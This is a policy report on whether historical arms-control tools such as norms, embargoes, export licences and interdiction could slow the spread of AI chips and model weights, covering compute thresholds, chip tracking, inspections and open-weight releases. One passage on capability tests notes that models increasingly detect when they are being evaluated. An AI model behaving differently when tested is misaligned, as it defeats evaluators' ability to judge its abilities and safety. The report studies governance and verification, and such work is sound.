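# Norms and interdiction against the spread of conventional weapons, and whether they transfer to AI

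## What norms, embargoes and interdiction are, and how states came to use them

For more than a century, states have tried to limit the spread of conventional weapons, meaning all weapons except nuclear, chemical and biological ones, from rifles to aircraft and missiles with ordinary warheads. They agree on rules about what to sell and to whom, ban sales to particular countries, require export licences, and stop ships. These methods suit a shipment of missiles, because the ship has a flag and a route, and a navy can board it and unload the missiles before they reach the buyer. A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file, so its holder can keep the original and send a copy abroad over the internet without going through customs. However, the model needs specialised chips to run, and these are physical goods that have to be shipped. This report asks whether the methods states developed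 to control weapons can also slow the proliferation of AI models, meaning their spread to states or groups that did not have them, and if so for how long.

### Four tools

A tool works by denial when it makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when a buyer pays for missiles that never arrive. It works by punishment when the act remains possible but brings a penalty, such as a prison term for the exporter. When the prospect of failure or punishment is enough to discourage an attempt, strategists call this deterrence by denial or deterrence by punishment. A tool can also work through reputation, when a government holds back because others would think worse of it and might deal with it less.

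A norm is a shared expectation about what states may make, sell or use, whether or not it is written in a treaty. States apply norms to themselves and to one another, mostly through concern for reputation and usually without a court or police to enforce them. A treaty puts the expectation in writing. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, for instance, sets criteria for approving weapons exports. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, or formally accept it after signing.

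An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons to a named state or group. A government can impose one on its own exporters, or the UN Security Council can impose one on every country's exporters. The Council does so under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it issue binding orders. Article 41 of that chapter covers measures "not involving the use of armed force". Member states must then carry out the embargo, and Vorrath (2024) explains in *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* that the neighbours of the embargoed territory and the big exporting countries matter most. A sanctions committee of the Council's fifteen members oversees each embargo. It decides by consensus and can approve exempted deliveries, and panels of experts help it monitor violations.

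Most economic sanctions hurt a government in order to change its conduct. Vorrath argues that an arms embargo aims instead to deny its target the means of fighting. It also signals disapproval, and the offer to lift it can serve as a bargaining chip. The scope of embargoes has widened. The 1992 resolution on Somalia covered little more than deliveries of weapons and military equipment, but the Council later added financing, training and technical advice.

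Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send listed items or technology abroad. The government publishes a list with technical specifications, and an exporter whose product meets them must apply for a licence, normally naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials then grant or refuse it. They ask about the buyer to guard against diversion, in which lawfully exported goods are passed to a user who was not authorised to have them. Lists also cover software and technical information, and catch-all rules extend the licence requirement to unlisted items if the end use is dangerous enough, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains in its guide to export controls on AI. The controls aim to deny goods to foreign buyers, and they threaten exporters at home with punishment for breaking the rules.

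Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment on its way to a buyer, so it works only when there is something in transit to stop. Customs officers do it in port under ordinary domestic law. It is harder on the high seas, where a ship is normally under the authority of only the state whose flag it flies, so a foreign navy needs that state's consent or some other legal ground to board. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to help states cooperate on such stops. Interdiction is the most direct form of denial, though losing a cargo also costs the smuggler money.

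### From Brussels to Wassenaar

Early versions of all four tools appear in the General Act of the Brussels Conference, which seventeen powers signed on 2 July 1890. The treaty's main purpose was to suppress the African slave trade, but some of its articles concerned guns. In the English text that The London Gazette printed in 1892, the powers banned the import of firearms, especially rifles, into all of Africa between 20° north and 22° south, and islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. Where a colonial government allowed guns in, the importer had to deposit them in a warehouse under state control.

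Officials could release for general sale only flintlocks with unrifled barrels and common gunpowder, according to the copy in the Qatar Digital Library's *Brussels Conference and general rules and procedure on slave traffic*. Rifles could go to colonial forces and to approved individuals, each weapon with a registration mark and each owner with a five-year licence. Arms crossing one power's territory to reach another's needed a government declaration that they were not for sale, much like the end-user certificates exporters ask for today. The powers also promised to tell one another what licences they had granted, confiscate smuggled guns, and adopt or propose laws to fine or imprison smugglers. The arms clauses ran for twelve years, then renewed automatically for two years at a time.

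Nobody who signed was giving up rifles. Neil Cooper, in *Submission to Committees on Arms Export Controls*, evidence that he gave the British Parliament in 2011, finds real humanitarian campaigning behind the Act, but also a colonial official's worry about facing a population "armed with first-class breech-loading rifles". Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, likewise concludes that the ban served the joint interests of empires then dividing up the continent, and traces its origins partly to a naval blockade off East Africa. The complaint that arms control protects those who already have the arms is about as old as arms control. (Cooper is wrong on one point: he lists the Act among the agreements that the United States never ratified, whereas the US Statutes at Large's *General Act for the repression of the African slave trade* carry a record of ratification in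 January 1892.)

The First World War left enormous stocks of surplus weapons, and in September 1919 the victors and their associates signed a successor treaty at Saint-Germain-en-Laye. The *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (1919), published in the UK Treaty Series, required parties to ban all exports of artillery, machine-guns, military rifles and the like, except those licensed for the use of governments that had joined. Parties also had to publish their licences every year and send copies to a central office under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The prohibited area now covered most of Africa, as well as the Arabian Peninsula, Persia, Transcaucasia and the Asian lands of the former Ottoman Empire.

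It also contained early rules for interdiction. In a maritime zone around Arabia from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf, no "native vessel" of under 500 tons could carry arms without a special licence, and most such vessels had to carry a cargo manifest. These rules did not apply to European steamers on the same route. A vessel counted as native if a native owned, equipped or commanded it, or if more than half the crew came from the surrounding coasts.

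The convention never came into force. The treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Convention for the control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (1919) shows six ratifications, none by a major arms producer, and no date of entry into force. The American refusal mattered most. In the US State Department letter *The Secretary of State to President Harding* (1922), Charles Evans Hughes objected that the parties would remain free to make and sell unlimited quantities of arms for themselves and their colonies, while the United States could no longer arm a Latin American state outside the convention or a people rising against oppression. He also expected the Senate to object to the League of Nations' role. The United States preferred to use its own law. The State Department's *Secretary of State to the Secretary General of the League of Nations* (1922) cites a law that let the president stop arms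 exports to countries in the Americas, and to those where the United States had extraterritorial jurisdiction, if American weapons were contributing to violence there. The European powers informally agreed to carry out the convention's provisions in Africa and the Middle East anyway, as Cooper records.

A second attempt, signed at Geneva in June 1925, stalled for a different reason. No seller wanted to bind itself while its competitors stayed free, so states made their ratifications conditional on one another's, which can leave everyone waiting indefinitely. Britain told Parliament in 1926 that it would be unwise to ratify unless the other arms-producing states did so at the same time. It had asked eleven governments, and there was "no immediate prospect" of that (Hansard 1926). By 1931 Britain, France, Denmark and Sweden had all ratified, but on condition that certain other powers did so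 too (Hansard 1931). The convention needed fourteen ratifications. In June 1934 Anthony Eden, answering for the government, counted nine effective ones and reported that the US Senate had agreed, provided that the convention first took effect for nine named powers, including Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union (Hansard 1934).

Licensing did outlast both conventions. Cooper notes that many states independently adopted the licensing systems discussed at Saint-Germain and Geneva, particularly in the 1930s, when public anger at arms merchants revived.

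After 1945 the purpose changed. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the West could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and fielded weapons, and did not want to try, so it relied on better technology. That advantage would be of little use if the Soviet bloc could buy equivalent technology, so the controls came to include dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The IT Law Wiki records that CoCom kept three lists, covering industrial goods, munitions and atomic energy. A member could block another member's proposed sale to the East.

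Arms sales within each bloc were close to a free-for-all, according to the usual account that Cooper cites. One notable effort at restraint outside the blocs was the Tripartite Declaration of 1950, under which the United States, Britain and France consulted in secret on arms for the Middle East, aiming to keep Israel and the Arab states in balance. They often agreed on a smaller delivery, or one spread over a longer period, instead of approving or refusing a sale outright.

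CoCom lost its main purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins, CoCom's seventeen members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up and closed it on 31 March 1994, but kept using its control lists in their national systems until they had a replacement. Thirty-three states approved that replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996. Russia, the main country CoCom was meant to restrict, was a founding member and helped write the new lists.

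The Wassenaar Arrangement is much looser than CoCom was. Its members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, but each writes the lists into its own law and decides on its own licences. The arrangement is a political commitment with no legal force, and no member can veto another's sale. Its *Initial Elements* (1996) gives the purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms through openness and "greater responsibility" in transfers, and names no country as the adversary. Every six months, members voluntarily report deliveries to non-members in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Members have also promised not to impede genuine civilian trade, in a clause quoted in the WTO's chapter on the arrangement.

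### Why conventional arms are a special case

Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. But any state may own tanks, rifles and fighter aircraft, and a government that wants to buy them can cite the right of self-defence recognised in the UN Charter. Officials deciding whether to license an artillery sale therefore have to judge the particular buyer and the circumstances at the time, and they can disagree in good faith.

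According to SIPRI, catch-all controls cover any unlisted item meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but cover unlisted items for ordinary military use only where the destination is under a UN arms embargo. Even these embargoes often allow arms supplies to the recognised government. In the four cases Vorrath examines most closely (Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic), the Security Council came to aim its embargoes mainly at armed groups and let state forces receive weapons under exceptions.

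There are also many sellers, so a buyer refused by one government can try another. The United States and the European Union together made an estimated 64% of major weapons sales in 2006–10, according to figures Cooper cites. But each EU member issues its own licences, and more than a third of sales came from sellers outside both.

Governments seldom board a foreign ship or bomb a factory over a lawful product. They have been more willing to do so when they thought the buyer should not have the weapon at all, so some of the best evidence on interdiction and force has to come from missile and nuclear programmes. Missiles are a borderline case, because the same rocket can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Missile and nuclear cases show what seizure and attack can achieve when states try hard, but their lessons need to be applied with care to rifles and to AI, because a nuclear programme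 depends on rare materials and large plants that most technologies do not need.

### What there is to control in AI

Most current AI models are neural networks. A very long list of numbers, called the model weights, determines how the network turns an input, such as a question, into an output. SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. Developers set the weights through training. They feed in data, measure how far the network's output is from what it should be, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The basic methods are publicly known. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) dates the underlying networks to between the 1960s and the 1980s, and credits recent graphics processors with making today's abilities possible.

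Compute is the processing power that those chips supply. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for the best chips of that year, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is about 32,000 chips running continuously for three months, which would require a building with a large power supply.

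The trained model is small by comparison. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on new inputs without repeating the training. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training did, although serving millions of users also takes a great many.

There are therefore two different things to control, chips and weights. Chips are goods, and a government can license them, embargo them or seize them at a port. Sending weights abroad is an intangible transfer, which means the export of technology as files, messages or know-how. Export law can cover it, but there is no physical shipment to inspect. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell only access, so customers send questions and receive answers without holding the file. Others release open-weight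 models, whose weights anyone can download, and cannot then recall the copies.

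## The view that the old tools can be applied to AI through chips and inspection

An arms control agreement is easiest to enforce when inspectors have something to find and count. Supporters of chip controls think inspectors could do this for AI, because training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips. They want governments to track those chips, inspect the buildings that house them, and block sales to buyers who might misuse them.

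### Four properties of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply.

Missile silos were visible enough in the Cold War that, under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces with satellites alone (and presumably spies), as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it uses so much power. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would draw some 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected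 that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people.

Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to hand them over, so embargoes, licences and seizures become possible again. A refusal also stays effective over time, because developers have to keep buying chips, much as an air force has to keep buying spare parts from whoever built its aircraft. Belfield argues that companies cannot usefully stockpile chips, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

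Arms treaties set numerical limits, such as how many missiles each side may deploy, and export control lists set technical specifications. For AI, the equivalent unit is the arithmetic operation. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most training the site could have done. That figure is also a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests, and compares this relationship to the way the quantity of fissile material affects a nuclear weapon's yield.

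Concentrated supply eases the problem that stalled the 1925 arms convention, because only a few sellers would have to agree. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He places the near-monopolies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and counts them all as allies. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists SMIC, a Chinese company, among the few that make cutting-edge chips, so the allies could not control all production without China.

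### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company) want governments to guard advanced chips as they guard enriched uranium. They aim to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. They do not expect export controls to restrain the superpowers, and rely on threats of sabotage instead.

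Under the plan, a seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Firms with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, and satellites would be used to look for undeclared sites. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips could face a fine, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. Inspectors would also verify the disposal of chips that owners declared broken or obsolete, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

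Unlike uranium, chips can report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds, which makes the method more practical than he suggests. Firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could disable a chip that was located in the wrong country or failed to obtain a regular authorisation code. It could also let each chip connect only to approved chips, so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these locks to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not to stop smuggling.

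They ask companies to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not from the best state hackers. They argue that keeping those hackers out could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Public release worries them more, because nobody can recall the copies. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, but they don't say who would inspect for violations or what the penalty would be.

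For models that companies run on their own servers, the proposed safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive capabilities. A virologist with a legitimate need could still get help. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing for these models, because good practice changes too fast for most agencies to keep up. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm.

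### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield proposes export controls that would let states buy advanced chips in return for meeting international standards. The model is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His Secure Chips Agreement would likewise bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. A state that broke the rules would lose access until it complied again.

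He sketches four phases. Each chip would first get a unique identity in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Suppliers would then record who was responsible for each chip, subject to random audits. Later chips would carry security features such as location checks. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the final phase. Almost all computing would remain free of controls, since the chips covered are roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

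Companies in each member state would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results. Regulators could halt a run that a company had failed to report. The international agency would set common standards and monitor whether states enforced them, perhaps eventually through inspections of data centres.

Belfield concedes that any such regime gives people a reason to smuggle chips, build their own or learn to manage with fewer. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was small and that a self-sufficient rival industry was years if not decades away. He also expects critics to complain, as they long have about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the regime divides the world into those who may have a dangerous technology and those who may not. He thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes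 China, given the two countries' hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. So China, which has the strongest reason to build outside the system, might well have no part in running it, although it could in principle gain from an agreement that offered a way out of the present restrictions.

### Verifying limits on training and research

Nuclear inspection has a better record than its reputation suggests. Baker reviewed agreements on non-proliferation, on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each, though these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violation. Weaker systems did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly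 strengthened the system.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of inspecting large-scale AI training could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Engineers would first have to develop ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data or code, at an acceptable price. Governments would also have to set up an initial, incomplete inspection system with the authority to expand quickly once there was political will. He notes that disclosing the location of a data centre would have precedent, since nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites and the superpowers even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases.

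Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, takes on the harder task of working out how governments could detect restricted AI research. He starts from a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The draft restricts some research as well as chips, because limits on chips alone would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms and data. Scher lists 28 detection mechanisms in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

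| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Controlled work environments |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data from spreading |

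Whistleblowers would have secure channels, rewards and perhaps asylum for their families. Scher's model for this scheme is an American securities programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. At declared companies, an AI system would read all the code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Reviewing training runs would make secret research less useful. A hidden team might test an idea on a small cluster, but to apply it at scale they would want one of the large monitored clusters, where a reviewer could spot the undeclared method.

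Governments would have to prohibit and prevent the restricted research, and Scher suggests that penalties could include prison. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. An international judge might approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an even stronger precedent for searches. It lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse, although no member has ever invoked that power.

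Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that it will get worse as AI improves. A secret project currently needs both chips and rare experts, and the experts might expose it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the project will need only chips, and far fewer people will be in a position to blow the whistle. Whistleblowing, his highest-ranked tool against secret projects, would therefore become less effective just when such an agreement mattered most.

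### Warning instead of limits

States that cannot agree to stop might still agree to tell each other what they are doing. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to the site if something looked wrong. The two governments would settle in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

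Daley draws his lessons from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections provided assurance, but also an opportunity to spy. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

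The three difficulties he warns of make one another worse. Following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, he argues that access which proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis. For instance, records detailed enough to show that a training run stayed within the rules might also show which power lines to cut. If the parties restrict access to protect such secrets, some doubt about compliance remains. Better AI analysis of the records helps the other side detect cheating, but also lets it infer more than it was meant to learn. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use the remaining doubt to demand more inspection, which exposes more secrets.

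The bargain also depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent. Daley points out that if the leader thinks it can win outright, it has no reason to give warning. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful. They argue that rules on how developers build and release frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

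Governments have so far agreed to much less than Daley's treaty. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, the two countries agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold talks in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The statements also set no penalty for failing to report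 an incident.

Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, he announced their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is a norm, with no declared items and no inspector. The United States also tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A supporter of chip controls would call this leverage, but it also adds to the Chinese grievance that Belfield expects to keep China out of his agency.

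Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", as a centrepiece of its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Developers would disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. Humans would have to be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. The announcement includes no penalty for a breach. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

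Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one, which is an argument for starting AI inspections modestly. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. But the process was slow. The IAEA dates from 1957, and Belfield notes that states did not agree on its inspection model until the early 1970s.

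### Defining what is forbidden

A ban is hard to enforce if the parties cannot agree on what it covers. Under the Brussels Act of 1890, officials could tell rifles from flintlocks by looking at the barrel, but no part of an AI model marks it as dangerous in the same way. The United States and China do not even use the same name for their talks. The American statement of September 2026 announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without discussing a specific definition.

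The most common proposal is to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. Belfield admits that a rule based on what a model can do would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training, when a thief could already have stolen the weights. Compute can be estimated before training, and a high threshold exempts small developers.

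The compute threshold is hard to keep at the right level. Belfield expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few of the largest models. Baker wants it to keep covering dangerous models even if they need less compute to train, which could mean lowering it. If a better algorithm cut the compute needed by nine-tenths, a model that once required 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. A threshold also covers little of the research behind such algorithms. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that about half the innovations used in two leading models took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

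Capability tests are meant to measure the danger directly. One of Baker's sample rules would stop a training run once the model reached a set level of skill at cyberattacks, and the ban on open-weight models with a virologist's skills would need a similar test. A test can show that a model can do something, but Scher warns that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of its abilities. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. He would therefore treat a high score as a reason to investigate, but would not take a low one as proof of safety.

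The two methods can work together, with compute determining which developers must report and tests helping to determine what they may release. Scher also considers listing the models that chips may run and forbidding all others. Inspectors would not need to define every dangerous model, but they would still have to judge which models were safe enough to list, and each chip would have to prove which model it was running. The nearest precedent he finds is copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record.

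## The view that AI capability is information and will spread regardless

Sceptics of AI controls expect trained models to spread much like pirated films, which one person can pass to everyone else after breaking the copy protection. They accept that governments can control chip shipments, but they think the capability will get out anyway, either because someone releases or steals the weights or because other developers learn to build an equivalent model for less money.

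### A shipment and a file

A missile can be in only one place at a time and can be fired only once, so an armed group needs new deliveries, each of which can be intercepted. In July 2025 Yemeni forces fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that holds much of northern Yemen, captured more than 750 tons of munitions and hardware on a single dhow, a traditional cargo boat. It was those forces' largest seizure of advanced Iranian weapons, according to CENTCOM's *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025), a press release from the US military command for the Middle East. To replace the weapons, Iran would have to build or buy more and find another boat.

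Suppose the cargo is a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a line that carries 10 gigabits a second delivers it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. The sender still has the original, and the recipient can make more identical copies. If someone cuts the connection halfway, the sender has lost a few minutes. *Artificial Influence* (2023) makes the same point about theft, noting that a thief can copy stolen weights across the internet but cannot do this with centrifuges, uranium ore or drugs.

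In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model for anyone to download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about four bits each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which the same line would carry in about 21 minutes. Seven providers offered access to the model on the day of its release. The licence requires larger companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they sell such access, but this would do little to stop a terrorist group from using the model.

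The example leaves out the chips needed to run the model and the owner, who may not want to share it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is beyond most individuals, but a company could buy or rent that many, and it is only one five-hundredth of the 32,000 chips in the earlier training example. An owner can also slow a theft. If a developer capped its outgoing connection at 10 megabits a second, for instance, the terabyte would take nine days to leave, which would give the security staff some time to notice. So the ease of copying matters most after a release or a successful theft, and until then the safety of the weights depends mainly on how well the owner protects them.

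### Objections to the nuclear model

Belfield and Hendrycks both borrow from nuclear controls. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that this is a mistake, partly because AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons have always dominated the politics of fission. Most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, and even many military ones will have little to do with weapons.

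Because of this generality, a ban would block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help both the person who repairs the flaw and the person who breaks in through it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one of two objections to relying on restrictions, the other being that restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

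Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as reliably as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own in time. Nuclear materials may be less different from chips than this suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common and reactors produce plutonium, but most states lack the industrial plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is a manufacturing bottleneck much like the one in chips. A better contrast is that a bomb still needs roughly as much fissile material as it did decades ago, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

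Their remaining objection is that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. But that gradual rise seems to make it worthwhile to limit a rival state to worse technology, which is all CoCom expected to do with the Soviet bloc's computers. Such limits help much less against a terrorist, who only needs a model good enough for one attack.

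### Falling costs and willing sellers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases her case on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so few developers can reach it and a government can watch them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is expensive to develop at first but then gets cheaper.

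Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept dropping. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is on this path, with often only a couple of years between a capability needing a world-class cluster and needing a gaming chip. The research group Epoch AI found an even shorter interval in August 2025. Its *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

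The UK government's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026 and found them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October Epoch AI, using different tests, put the gap at 6 to 7 months, so it may not be closing steadily. Diplomacy has seldom taken only months, as the stalled arms convention of 1925 showed. On either estimate, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would come into force only after several generations of the models it was meant to restrict had been released.

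AI companies are also less cooperative than arms makers, who depend on governments for orders and licences. AI companies sell to the public, and Horowitz and Kahn point out that they profit by making their models widely available. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, says Chinese laboratories first released their weights for a similar reason: they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. Xi Jinping then committed China to open-source AI in a July 2026 speech, the same week Moonshot announced Kimi K3. An American ban on open weights would not bind those laboratories. Lambert warns that it would leave Americans using models with guardrails on hacking while everyone else had capable Chinese models to probe American defences.

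### Breaches that nobody sees

Arms control has mostly relied on things that outsiders can observe, such as tests, numbers of weapons, or their use. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article for Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, Dumbacher (2025) finds that binding rules have formed around "kinetic" technologies, which have direct physical effects. Aircraft, spaceflight, poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear fission all led to treaties, though the one on germ weapons has little means of enforcement. Technologies that work through information have been regulated much less. Computer networks led to UN expert reports and non-binding promises, and the radio spectrum is coordinated through the International Telecommunication Union. Automation has led to no international rules or coordination, although armies have used it since the Second World War.

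Dumbacher's explanation is that leaders feel less urgency about controlling a technology when its harm is intangible and its uses are ambiguous, particularly if their country would lose an advantage. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, would also be an information technology, and Dumbacher sees no reason to expect it to be an exception.

The pattern is less consistent than the argument requires. The International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations are in fact a binding treaty, while autonomous weapons, which Dumbacher counts as kinetic, are covered only by a political declaration. States obey the radio rules largely because interference spoils everyone's signals, and because the victim can detect it and often trace it. An effective norm may therefore depend less on whether a technology causes physical destruction than on whether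 others can notice a violation.

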